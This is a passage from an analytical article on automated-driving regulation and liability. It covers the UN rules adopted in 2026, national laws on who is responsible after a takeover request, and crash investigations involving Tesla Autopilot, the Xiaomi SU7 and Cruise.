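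The regulation allows for severe failures that may leave the system unable to meet its requirements. The system must then "aim at enabling a safe transition of control back to the driver". The maker has to declare which severe failures will trigger an immediate stop and how the system will hand over control when they occur, and the approval process tests whether those strategies work. This answers Koopman for the faults that are likely to occur in a large fleet. For rarer faults, the regulation requires the system to aim for a safe handover and the maker's strategies to be tested. This is less than a duty to keep control, though it is hard to see how any law could make a system steer after its computer has failed.

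The objection is stronger in the United States, which has no equivalent of Regulation 157. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, a May 2026 law-firm analysis, no federal safety rule for automated driving systems was in force. A company could build a system that meets the J3016 definition and still have no federal duty to include a backup computer.

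### The 2026 UN regulations

Regulation 157 covers one kind of system on one kind of road. On 24 June 2026, six years to the day after its adoption, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two broader instruments for systems at Level 3 and above. Their names and document numbers are easy to confuse:

- UN Regulation No. 185, from document 2026/137, belongs to the 1958 agreement. Like Regulation 157, it binds the countries that apply it.
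- Global Technical Regulation No. 26, from document 2026/139, belongs to a separate agreement of 1998, whose members include the United States, China and Canada. It is a template that each country may turn into domestic law.

Their technical requirements are the same, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT. The rules divide automated features into those that need a fallback user (ADSF-1) and those that do not (ADSF-2). An ADSF-1 feature must verify that the fallback user is ready before it transfers control. If there is no fallback user, or the user does not respond, the system must bring the vehicle to a safe stop.

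The duty to verify readiness is the main protection against handing a moving car to somebody who has grabbed the wheel while still half asleep. One test is whether the person is looking at what the text calls "the driving task relevant area". In April 2026 the Netherlands, Britain, Canada and the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, proposed guidance on what that area includes. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists the proposed zones as the windscreen, the side windows, the three mirrors and the instrument display. A look at one zone might be enough, depending on the feature and the situation.

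A gaze check can establish that a person is looking in the right place, but not that they have understood the traffic. A glance at the instruments, for example, would be little evidence that they had noticed a lorry ahead. The proposal allows a stricter test where the situation calls for one, but it leaves much to the manufacturer's judgement.

Britain, the Netherlands and the same campaign group also proposed guidance that a system should continuously present enough information for a user to be able to take over, even before it requests this, for example through ambient lighting or colour changes on the dashboard. A user who looked up from a film would then at least know whether the system was driving. Britain also proposed guidance that a system must be able to detect and respond to a police officer's signal to pull over, but that a feature with a fallback user may do so by transferring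 control to that person.

These rules set fewer numerical requirements than Regulation 157. The Japanese co-chair of the working group told the World Forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the maker's safety management, its documented safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict tests with pass marks (session report, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The maker must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and an authority or assessor reviews the evidence.

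This approach suits a rulebook that has to cover motorway cars, buses and driverless taxis, since no single notice period could be right for all of them. It also makes the fairness of a warning harder for outsiders to check, because they can time a ten-second wait but need judgement to decide whether a maker tested its takeover procedure on enough ordinary people. In April the European Commission proposed guidance on tests of the fallback response that dropped earlier references to the number of users and to statistical methods for choosing it. A companion proposal on tests with users, however, asked makers to explain their participant numbers and not to rely only on engineers.

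The working group has left for later several questions about how automated driving ends, including deactivation and the transition to driver assistance, which are on its list of provisions that need improvement. Germany and Britain proposed in December 2025 that a system should be able to fall back to assisted driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. Regulation 157 forbids this kind of change. It might make a handover gentler, because the car would keep helping with the steering, but the person would have to realise that they were now responsible for watching the road.

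The experts also withdrew a draft explanation of how features with and without a fallback user reach a safe stop, because the group had not fully explored the differences. In an April paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE International pointed out that the rules do not define an unsafe stopping place or require makers to report a vehicle that makes its safe stop in such a place. At least two rounds of amendments are to follow, and GlobalAutoRegs lists user safety among the subjects for the group's next session, in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026.

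Reports conflict on when the rules will take effect. UN News (2026) reported in June that they would do so in about a month, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* repeated the estimate. But François Guichard, the secretary of the UN working party on automated vehicles, told the news agency AFP to expect January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

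The legal notice supports Guichard. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 agreement of Regulation 185 on 30 July 2026. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, the regulation will count as adopted and take effect at the end of that period, about 30 January 2027. The one-month estimate may have come from the time it took to issue the notice, but Regulation 185 was not in force in early December 2026.

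The global regulation, by contrast, has no date on which it starts to bind carmakers, and the vote in June did not by itself change anything for American buyers. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party to the 1998 agreement is expected to begin its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and to notify the World Forum if it decides it cannot.

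### When the law makes the person responsible again

UN rules govern what an automated driving system must do. National and state laws determine who is responsible for the driving, and they differ in how they define the moment when that responsibility transfers.

| Law | Who answers while the system drives | When responsibility passes to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Model act of 2019 | The company | When the person deliberately takes over |
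| Utah, Level 3 | The system | When the system disengages |
| Utah, Levels 4 and 5 | The system | When a human begins to operate the vehicle |
| Germany, Level 3 | The person remains the driver but may look away | When a request sounds or the need to take over is obvious |
| Britain, with a person in charge | The authorised company | When the person takes control or the notice period ends |

Under Utah's code, a Level 3 system that has issued a takeover request is responsible for driving lawfully "until disengagement", while a Level 4 or 5 system remains responsible until a human begins to operate the vehicle. The rule for Levels 4 and 5 is close to the model act. The Level 3 rule does not require a human to do anything before the system's responsibility ends. If a Level 3 system issues a request and its computer fails three seconds later, the system has disengaged, so on a literal reading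 it is no longer responsible, although the person may still be reaching for the wheel.

A court might avoid that result by reading "disengagement" to mean a completed handover. Regulation 157's requirement to keep driving would also make the case rare, but that regulation does not apply in Utah. Utah's distinction follows the logic of J3016, which shows how a technical definition can settle a legal question its drafters did not address.

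Germany's Road Traffic Act, amended in 2017 to allow Level 3, takes the opposite approach from the model act. A person who switches on an automated driving function and uses it as intended is still the driver, even while not steering. She may turn her attention away from the traffic, but she must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system requests it, or when she recognises, or should recognise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold.

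In Germany, the legal driver stays the same throughout a Level 3 trip, so the law doesn't have to define a moment when that role transfers. A court asks whether the driver did what the law required of her at the time. If the system causes a crash in a traffic jam while she is properly answering messages, she has probably done nothing wrong, but if she slept through a request to take over, she has breached her duty. The vehicle must record when control changed, a request sounded or the system malfunctioned, so that a court has evidence.

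This flexible standard is workable in German law partly because injured people don't depend on it for compensation. The vehicle's keeper is liable without proof of fault, and compulsory insurance pays. The standard's weakness is its reference to obvious circumstances, which raises the same difficulty that Koopman sees in J3016's reference to evident failures.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a "user-in-charge", a person who is in a position to control the vehicle but isn't doing so. While an authorised feature is driving, that person cannot be convicted of offences that arise from the way the vehicle drives. A company, the authorised self-driving entity, answers to the regulator for the vehicle's behaviour instead. The immunity ends when the person takes control or when the notice period after a takeover request runs out.

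The second of these endings puts the fair-warning view into law. A person can become responsible again by doing nothing, which the model act would never allow. To balance this, Parliament's act requires the vehicle to keep driving safely throughout the notice period and to deal safely with a person who fails to respond. Parliament left much of the detail, including the length of the notice, to secondary legislation. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the whole act into effect in the second half of 2027.

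China has set rules for what an automated driving system must do before settling the legal position of the person using it. Its mandatory standard, GB 44721, came out on 30 July 2026 and will extend from new vehicle types to all types in July 2028. According to GlobalAutoRegs, if the fallback user of a Level 3 system fails to take over, the system must carry out a stopping manoeuvre and be capable of changing lanes to do so. This goes further than Regulation 157, which lets a car stop in its own lane at up to 60 km/h. Traffic law governs the user's legal position, and a national draft appeared only in August 2026. Shenzhen had already legislated for its own roads in 2022. Under its rules, if an automated vehicle with a human driver is at fault in a crash, the driver pays compensation and may then claim from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash.

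These laws would treat the sleeping commuter very differently. Her car issues a request to take over, waits ten seconds and stops in its lane, and another driver runs into it. Under the model act, the company was the driver the whole time. Under Utah's wording, the system is responsible until it disengages, which happens once the car is stationary under a design like Regulation 157's. In Germany, she was the driver throughout and had broken her duty to stay alert. In Britain, her immunity had ended with the notice period, while the car was still braking. Widen and Koopman would set a grace period after a request, during which nobody could blame the person for a crash.

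The British rule is the clearest of these to apply, because an investigator needs only a time from the recorder. It also depends most on the notice being long enough, since it treats a person who has fainted the same way as one who is ignoring the alarm. Prosecutors and courts can consider the difference, but it does not affect the immunity.

### Which carmakers offer the bargain

Some of the few carmakers that offered Level 3 systems have since withdrawn them. Honda built only about 100 Level 3 Legend saloons, leased them in Japan and later ended the model. Mercedes-Benz won German approval for its Drive Pilot under Regulation 157 in December 2021 and eventually raised its top speed in Germany to 95 km/h (59 mph). It left the feature out of the revised S-Class it presented in January 2026 and turned to a Level 2 system that also works on city streets. The German press reported early in 2026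 that BMW was making a similar choice for its 7 Series. Stellantis, the owner of Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, developed a Level 3 system but shelved it in 2025.

Other companies are moving the other way. In December 2025 China's industry ministry approved Level 3 cars from Changan for designated roads in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h, and from BAIC for designated roads in Beijing at up to 80 km/h. General Motors plans to introduce a feature in 2028 that lets drivers look away from the road, starting with an electric Cadillac.

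Mercedes-Benz and BMW withdrew their Level 3 systems in Germany, which doesn't have the strict rule that some worry would keep such systems off the market. Cost and weak demand explain the withdrawals better than legal exposure does. The systems needed expensive backup hardware and worked only on certain roads, often only behind other traffic, while a much cheaper Level 2 system could be used almost everywhere.

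Mercedes-Benz made the best-known promise about liability in 2022, when it told journalists that it would accept legal responsibility for the car while Drive Pilot was driving. The promise depended on the person following the conditions of use, including responding to takeover requests, so it covered the system's mistakes but not the person's failure to take over. It was also narrower than the formal declaration that the model act requires. A statement to the press may influence a settlement, but a crash victim would still have to rely on product liability law or on the insurer.

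## The view that the human is the driver throughout

The carmakers that abandoned Level 3 returned to driver assistance, which involves no handover for the law to regulate. The person in the driver's seat is the driver for the whole trip, and the system is a tool that may stop at any moment. Holders of this view agree with the drafters of the 2019 model act that a vehicle should have exactly one driver at a time, but they want that driver to be the human, whereas the act chooses the company.

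This is the arrangement most people encounter, and systems sold under it are becoming more capable. More than 30 percent of new passenger cars in China can follow a navigation route using driver assistance, according to Gov.cn's *China Issues Mandatory Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems* (2026).

### The case for a tool that may let go

The first attraction of this view is legal certainty. A court need not decide when responsibility passed to the person, because the person was responsible throughout. In February 2026 China's Supreme People's Court published a guiding case about a man who had relied on driver assistance while drunk and asleep. The court held him responsible (AFP, *China top court says drivers responsible despite autonomous technology*, 2026). According to Caixin's *China’s Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026), the rule applies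 even to a driver who has left the driver's seat, and courts across the country are to follow it.

European regulators take the same view. The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in April 2026 after 18 months of testing. The RDW said the software "is not self-driving" and that the driver must keep control, according to The Next Web's *Toyota’s FSD-like system arrives in 2028, but the driver stays liable*. Carmakers must repeat this in advertising and at dealerships.

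The United States has no federal statute on liability for automated driving, so state law governs it. A Toyota driver fell asleep and hit an oncoming car, and in July 2026 the Arizona Supreme Court rejected a claim that the Toyota was defective because it lacked a lane-departure warning. Legal Newsline's *Ariz. SC refuses to blame Toyota for sleeping driver’s crash* quotes the court on the driver's "fundamental responsibility to maintain control of the vehicle". The car had no system that could have been driving, so the ruling does not decide a Level 2 case, but it shows how readily a court starts from the assumption that the person at the wheel is responsible.

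Carmakers divide the work in the same way in their instructions. When the Chinese carmaker NIO launched a navigation feature in 2020, it told owners in the user guide never to equate the feature with autonomous driving, according to *小米SU7事故后* (2025), a Southern Metropolis Daily article on responsibility in crashes like the one described below. Tesla warns in its owner's manual that Autopilot may not work properly in rain, snow or ice.

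The second attraction is that the driver can always override the system immediately by steering or braking, as with ordinary cruise control. Under Regulation 157 or at Level 4, by contrast, the system may delay the handover.

The third is candour. A manufacturer that cannot guarantee ten more seconds of driving after a warning should not tell its customers that they may read while the system drives. If it tells them to watch the road, it promises only help, and a driver who loses that help still has the car under control. On this view, a drop-out is a nuisance, much like cruise control cutting out on a hill.

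This view depends on the driver actually watching. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, fears that people will not know when they must watch. In *UNECE talks could accelerate “Level 2++” driving in Europe*, ETSC points out that two cars may both steer, change speed and overtake, while the driver of one is fully responsible and the driver of the other is not. It also notes that American research has found no clear evidence that driver assistance makes roads safer. Even so, UN delegates endorsed rules in January 2026 that permit previously restricted assistance features, according to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026).

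### Autopilot's last second

The best-known evidence on drop-outs comes from an investigation by the American regulator NHTSA into Tesla cars that hit stationary emergency vehicles. NHTSA opened it in August 2021 and upgraded it in June 2022 to an engineering analysis (EA22-002) covering an estimated 830,000 cars. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) describes 16 crashes into emergency and road-maintenance vehicles, which injured 15 people and killed one. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact.

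The document does not support the conclusion many people drew from it, that Tesla had designed Autopilot to switch itself off and leave the driver with the blame. It does not explain why Autopilot disengaged in each crash, and some drivers may have disengaged it themselves by braking or wrenching the wheel at the last instant. Tesla would also have had little to gain legally, because Autopilot is a Level 2 system and the human was already the driver before it disengaged.

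The seconds before the disengagement are more troubling. In the crashes with video, the emergency scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. Data from 11 of the crashes showed that no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before the collision. For most of the approach, then, Autopilot was steering towards a stopped vehicle and the driver did not intervene. If it had kept steering through the final second, the result would probably have been the same.

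These drivers had not obviously broken the rules either. In all 11 cases the car had detected hands on the wheel, and in nine of them Autopilot issued no attention alert until the last minute before the crash. In four, it issued none at all after the driver last switched it on. NHTSA concluded that drivers might comply with Tesla's attention checks as designed and still not supervise the car.

The agency closed the investigation in April 2024. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports a review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 211 of them the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died. Investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of these frontal crashes:

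| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

An attentive driver had time to act in most of these crashes, so defenders of driver assistance can fairly say that the system's failure was survivable and that the driver failed to catch it. But in 82 percent of the incidents for which NHTSA could establish the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or did not brake at all, which means these drivers were not supervising the car.

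NHTSA put much of this down to design. It called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak attention checks with a system that drivers could switch on almost anywhere. It also criticised the name Autopilot, since rivals preferred words such as "assist" or "team". Other makers' systems let a driver adjust the steering and then resumed automatically, but Autopilot resisted such adjustments and then switched its steering off, which could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving.

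In December 2023 Tesla recalled every car it had built with Autopilot, conceding that its controls might sometimes be insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. The remedy was better attention checks, so the human remained the driver. Crashes have continued. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed freeway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, the driver reportedly told investigators he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, though they had not confirmed that the system was active. In March NHTSA had upgraded a separate investigation of that system, covering about 3.2 million cars, to examine whether it detects when glare or dust blinds its cameras and warns the driver properly.

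### The Xiaomi crash, second by second

On the night of 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on the Dezhou–Shangrao Expressway in Anhui Province, China, and caught fire. All three students aboard died. Roadworks had closed their side of the road and diverted traffic onto the opposite carriageway. Xiaomi published a summary of the car's data three days later, which Zhu, in *Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle crash in Anhui leaves 3 dead*, reproduced:

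| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | Navigation-assisted driving switches on, at 116 km/h (72 mph) |
| 22:28:17 | The car issues a mild distraction alert |
| 22:36:48 | The car tells the driver to hold the wheel |
| 22:44:24 | The system warns of an obstacle ahead and begins to slow the car |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, steers 22 degrees left and presses the brake pedal to 31 percent |
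| 22:44:26 | The driver steers 1 degree right, with the brake pedal at 38 percent |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits the barrier at an estimated 97 km/h (60 mph) |
| 22:44:28 | The automatic emergency call triggers |

Strictly, this was not a drop-out, because the driver ended the assistance herself. In practice it was little different, because the system drove until it met something it could not handle and left her between two and four seconds to act, based on the whole-second times in the log.

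The lower figure looks more likely. A Chinese newspaper report, *三问小米SU7惨烈车祸* (2025), put the car about 64 metres from the obstacle when the warning came, which it would cover in two seconds at 116 km/h. Xiaomi had advertised a stopping distance of 35.5 metres from 100 km/h. At the same rate of braking, the car would need about 48 metres to stop from 116 km/h, leaving the driver half a second to react and brake fully. TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three* (2025) cites an American average of 2.3 seconds for responding to an urgent alert. The driver responded in about one second, faster than most people would have, but could not stop in time.

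Emergency braking did not save her either. Xiaomi said the function did not respond to obstacles such as traffic cones, water-filled barriers, rocks or animals.

Whether the driver should have coped with the diversion anyway depends on what she could see before the warning. Zhang Kangkang, who holds a doctorate from Tsinghua University's automotive department, told Southern Metropolis Daily that a driver who was not speeding and took over in time should have been able to follow it, although two seconds might not be enough. Zhang added that takeover time is a Level 3 concept, and that at Level 2 taking the wheel transfers nothing. On the strictest version of this view, the two seconds are legally irrelevant because the driver could have acted at any point on the approach to the roadworks.

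All the public evidence about those seconds came from Xiaomi. Zhang Xiang, the secretary-general of an international association for intelligent vehicles, complained in the same article that the carmaker is both player and referee in such cases, since it can choose which data to disclose. Xiaomi gave driving data to the police, but outsiders could not check, for example, whether the system had fully released control when the driver took over.

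China's industry ministry responded within three weeks by telling carmakers to stop advertising driver assistance as "autonomous" or "smart" driving. In September 2025 Xiaomi recalled 116,887 cars of the same version for a software update because, according to Jiemian's *Xiaomi recalls 116,887 SU7 EVs over highway assist safety risk*, the motorway assistance might recognise hazards poorly or warn of them inadequately in rare extreme situations.

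A mandatory standard for driver assistance, GB 47955-2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets requirements for performance, data recording, instructions and user training. Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* dates the start of the work to 2024, before the crash. The April 2026 draft kept the driver responsible for the driving task, according to Internet Info Agency's *Draft Mandatory National Standard for Level 2 ADAS Released* (2026). But it would also prevent a system from being switched on again for a set time if the driver had taken hands or eyes off the task too often. Xiaomi was among the companies that helped to write the draft. In August 2026 four agencies began a year-long campaign that includes checks on whether makers have tested these functions adequately and whether their marketing matches what the cars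 can do.

### A late disengagement does not show who was driving

A car travelling at 70 mph covers about 16 metres in half a second. If a system gives up control at that distance from a parked lorry, the approach has already made the crash unavoidable. A record of the moment of impact will show a human driving, or nobody, but this won't help explain the cause.

Even if the human was legally the driver throughout, the timing of the system's disengagement still matters in deciding whether the system contributed to the crash, and so in any claim against the maker. It also affects crash statistics. If carmakers counted only crashes in which a system was engaged at impact, many of the 16 crashes in EA22-002 might have been left out.

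Crash reporting rules also cover systems that switched off shortly before impact. In 2021 NHTSA ordered carmakers to report crashes in which an automated driving system or Level 2 system had been active in the 30 seconds before impact, according to The Drive's *Tesla Autopilot Crashed Much More Than Other Driver-Assist Systems*. The agency loosened other parts of the order in 2025 but kept the 30-second window. Tesla's published safety statistics attribute a crash to Autopilot if the system was on at any time in the last five seconds before impact.

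At 70 mph, a vehicle travels more than 900 metres in 30 seconds, so NHTSA's window will include some crashes in which the driver had taken over calmly and then made an unrelated mistake. That is tolerable in an order meant to find possible defects, where missing a case is worse than checking one too many, but the window would be a poor rule for assigning blame.

Tesla's five-second window would cover the typical crash in EA22-002 and the Xiaomi crash, but it may miss some crashes that take longer to happen. NHTSA found 55 crashes in which drivers had apparently overridden Autopilot's steering unintentionally. Of these, 43 happened less than five seconds after the override, so the other 12 may fall outside the window.

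Tesla's other counting rules probably matter more than the window. The company generally counts only crashes severe enough to set off an airbag, a seat-belt tensioner or a similar device, and NHTSA calculated that airbags deploy in 18 percent of the crashes that American police record. Tesla can also miss a severe crash if the car has no mobile signal or the impact breaks its antenna. These limits apply to its figures for driving both with and without Autopilot, but they would make Tesla's crash rate look too low in a comparison with national crash totals.

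Drivers cannot always say whether the system failed or they turned it off. Kyle Shanahan, the head coach of the San Francisco 49ers, had used Autopilot for nine years. In July 2026 he was driving a Tesla at 20 mph in Palo Alto with Autopilot on when a phone slid off his lap. He looked down for it, and the car crossed into oncoming traffic and hit a Mercedes. Shanahan broke several bones, and the other driver was not hurt. DeMattia, in *'It's Always Your Fault'*, quotes him wondering "whether it malfunctioned or whether I knocked it off" and saying he did not yet know.

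Shanahan took the blame regardless, as this view says a driver should, which settles his own position well enough. It does not settle whether the other driver, whom early reports wrongly blamed, might also have a claim against Tesla. That depends on what the system did while Shanahan was looking down, which only the car's data can show.

Another driver was more certain, but apparently mistaken. In 2026 a Tesla ran into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver said that Autopilot had been on, and the woman's family sued both Tesla and the driver, as Stan (2026) reported in *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal crash investigator, found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot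 In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

### Supervising a system that is almost always right

Koopman objects that the view assigns people a job they cannot do. In the essay *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman imagines a car meant to stop at stop signs. If it misses half of them, its driver will be ready to brake at every one. If it has stopped at 999 in a row, hardly anyone will be ready when it runs the thousandth. Experiments on automation complacency have tested this effect.

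Koopman therefore argues that blaming the supervisor is not a plan for safety. He says that when a crash is attributed to inattention, investigators should ask whether the car detected the inattention and how it responded. A good system would warn the driver, drive more cautiously and finally come to a suitable stop. Xiaomi's summary records a distraction alert and a warning to hold the wheel, then no further alert for seven and a half minutes, until the obstacle. The driver may have been paying attention all that time, or the monitor may have been unable to tell whether the driver was.

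Koopman also separates a system's limitations from its misbehaviour. A driver can work with a clear limitation, such as a car never responding to traffic lights. A car that stops at most of them is more dangerous, because its driver learns to rely on it. Koopman would count sudden swerves, and limits that an ordinary person could not recognise, as design defects, regardless of what is in the manual.

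Better monitoring might, however, keep people attentive enough, and the Chinese draft's lock-out is an attempt to back monitoring with consequences. Koopman accepts that Level 2 can be made safe under such conditions. The objection is to the version of this view in which the maker need only name the human as driver. That version is commercially attractive because of what Koopman calls the "Level 2 loophole", the selling of a near-robotaxi as driver assistance.

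### Benavides v. Tesla

An American jury has considered whether a carmaker can share responsibility for a crash with the driver. In 2019 a Tesla with Autopilot on ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at a Florida junction, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. Tesla argued that he alone was at fault, partly because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control.

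In August 2025 the jury put two thirds of the blame on the driver and one third on Tesla. FreightWaves' *Autonomous trucking faces growing product liability risks* reports that the jury ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. According to AI Standard of Care, an anonymous online guide to liability, the plaintiffs had argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads, monitored their attention poorly and oversold what it could do. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom, who had presided at the trial, refused to overturn the verdict.

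The jury accepted that the man at the wheel, not Autopilot, was the driver. It gave him most of the blame but still held the company liable for how it had designed and sold Autopilot. The verdict does not bind other courts, and the Arizona judges would probably have been less receptive to such a claim. James Morse, a judge on the appeal court below them, warned in the Toyota case that litigation could make driver assistance much more expensive and so slow the spread of technology that saves lives.

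Few victims could mount such a case. The maker holds the data, expert analysis of the software is expensive, and even the maker's engineers may not be able to explain why a machine-learning system acted as it did. One remedy is a rebuttable presumption, under which a court presumes the maker liable unless the maker proves otherwise. Koopman's *A Simple Rule for Level 2++ Safety Accountability* (April 2026) proposes a liability presumption for the most capable assistance systems. Such a presumption need not excuse a drunk or sleeping driver, since the maker could use its own data to prove what happened. It would leave the maker liable where those data have gaps, which seems right when the maker decides what the car records.

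From 9 December 2026, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive will allow courts to presume a defect where technical complexity makes one excessively hard to prove, and to order defendants to disclose evidence. These rules apply at every SAE level of automation.

China's Supreme People's Court has also qualified its position since the sleeping driver case, which concerned criminal liability. In September 2026 it issued an opinion on compensation, including for crashes caused by both a driver's fault and a defect in the assistance system. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide to Chinese law in this field, the opinion also allows courts to make manufacturers hand over complete event data when it is needed to establish the cause of a crash.

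## The view that the vehicle must always be able to park itself

Driver assistance and Level 3 both rely on a person in the driver's seat when the system fails. Some engineers and companies think safety should not depend on that person. They argue that nobody should sell a system that does all the driving until it can also end every trip by stopping somewhere safe on its own. An occupant may still choose to take the wheel, but nobody should come to harm because she didn't. These engineers and companies would therefore skip part-time automation that depends on a standby driver.

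### Why skip the standby driver

Google and Ford held this view a decade ago. *Passing the (Driving) Baton* (2017), a briefing for car-parts suppliers by the law firm Warner Norcross + Judd, contrasted them with General Motors, BMW, Volvo and Tesla, which preferred to automate driving step by step. Google had tried part-time automation first, and in 2013 it filmed some employees napping or putting on make-up at up to 56 mph while using a prototype motorway feature. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, later gave this behaviour as its reason for dropping features that rely on a driver to step in.

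Companies have since changed their positions. Ford closed its Level 4 venture, Argo AI, in 2022 and sells hands-free driver assistance, while General Motors' subsidiary Cruise ran driverless taxis in San Francisco.

The argument for doing without a standby driver is that some people will not respond to a takeover request, because they are asleep, ill or confused, so the car needs a way to stop without them. Riender Happee of Delft University of Technology, who coordinated a European research project on handovers, came close to this conclusion in Robohub's *Split-second decisions* (2017): "the technology always has to be ready to resolve the situation". If the car can always resolve the situation, safety no longer depends on the standby driver. Regulation 157's stopping manoeuvre only partly meets this need, because it may end in a traffic lane.

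Warner Norcross + Judd added a legal reason. The firm said handovers are most dangerous when the person is least alert and the need is most urgent, and that someone hurt in one could argue that a reasonable design would have forced the car to stop instead. It also expected drivers who grow up with automation to get less practice and be worse at taking over. Both points were forecasts. If the second is right, the case for Level 3, which relies on a person to take over, gets weaker the longer Level 3 is in successful use.

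Another reason for this view is that some people cannot drive at all. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026), an engineering paper from August, lists the inclusion of people with physical or cognitive impairments among the possible benefits of automation. A blind person travelling alone cannot use a Level 3 car, because she cannot be its fallback user.

The companies that run driverless taxis now argue mainly from their safety records. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Sataua (2026) reports Waymo's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries or worse. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautioned in the same article that Waymo's software and cars keep changing, so the older miles may be of little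 use in judging today's product. Waymo opened freeway trips to California passengers only in November 2025, so most of the miles were presumably on slower streets, where stopping is easier. Still, the record is strong evidence that a car can operate without a standby driver on those streets.

Supporters of a step-by-step approach can reply that this standard delays a useful product for years. So far, the companies that meet it run fleets in selected cities, and few individuals can buy a comparable vehicle.

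### How a system plans a safe stop

To stop safely, a system must first detect that it should not continue. Kröger and Brettin collected nearly 30 reasons not to continue and sorted them into three groups. Some arise within the operating conditions, such as a crash, a failed sensor, a software error, a lost radio link, sudden fog or an occupant who grabs the controls. Others arise at the limits of those conditions, such as when a driver fails to take over at the motorway exit. The third group covers whatever the designers did not consider, including combinations of events that they ruled out as too unlikely.

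The reason a car has to stop affects what it can still do. In fog, it can steer and brake normally, but its sensors cannot detect things far away. A steering fault may leave it unable to reach the shoulder even if its sensors work normally. The system has to work out which stopping places the car can still reach and then compare their risks.

| Where the car stops | What it must still be able to do | Main dangers |
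|---|---|---|
| In its lane | Brake and stay in the lane | Other vehicles hit it or queue behind it |
| On the shoulder | Also watch beside and behind, and change lanes | Fast traffic passes close by, and rejoining it is hard |
| At an exit or parking place | Keep driving, perhaps for minutes, despite the problem | A second fault occurs on the way |

On a motorway, stopping in a lane is usually the worst choice. A driver approaching at 70 mph who realises from 100 metres away that the car ahead is stationary has about three seconds to act. The approaching vehicle may be using driver assistance, and many of the Autopilot crashes that NHTSA reviewed involved stationary vehicles. Stopping in a lane is less dangerous in a town, where traffic is slower and drivers are used to stopped cars.

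Moving a damaged car to a better place, which engineers call limping, has its own risks. Kröger and Brettin point out that the car could swerve and stop in an even worse lane, or lose contact with the remote worker helping it. It could also surprise drivers who expected it to stay where it was.

Roadside equipment could help automated cars find a safe place to stop. *Prototyping and Evaluation of Infrastructure-assisted Transition of Control for Cooperative Automated Vehicles* (Coll-Perales, Schulte-Tigges and colleagues, 2021) describes field trials of two ways to help cars approaching roadworks. In the simpler scheme, a roadside unit broadcast the same hazard warning to every car. If a driver then failed to take over and parked cars lined the road, the automated car had to stop in the driving lane. In the other scheme, the unit also sent each car the position of a free section of the parking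 lane where it could stop. The second scheme helped cars much more in finding a safe place. However, it works only on roads with the equipment, and a sudden fault may leave no time to use it.

Every option requires part of the car to keep working after a fault. A car at speed cannot fail safely by switching off, as many machines can, so its designers have to duplicate whatever it needs to stop. Waymo's published safety report describes a second computer that can bring the car to a safe stop if the main one fails, along with backup steering, braking and power, and a separate collision-avoidance system. Kröger and Brettin warn against identical spares, since one cause can disable both. They draw on the example of nuclear plants, where operators make emergency power more reliable by using diesel generators of different designs.

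Backups protect against components that break, but they help much less when every component works and the software misunderstands what is happening around the car, as a crash in San Francisco showed.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the pedestrian signal when oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver in a Nissan hit her and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi with nobody aboard, which also hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath.

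Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timings in their reports:

| Time from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.9 seconds before | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph |
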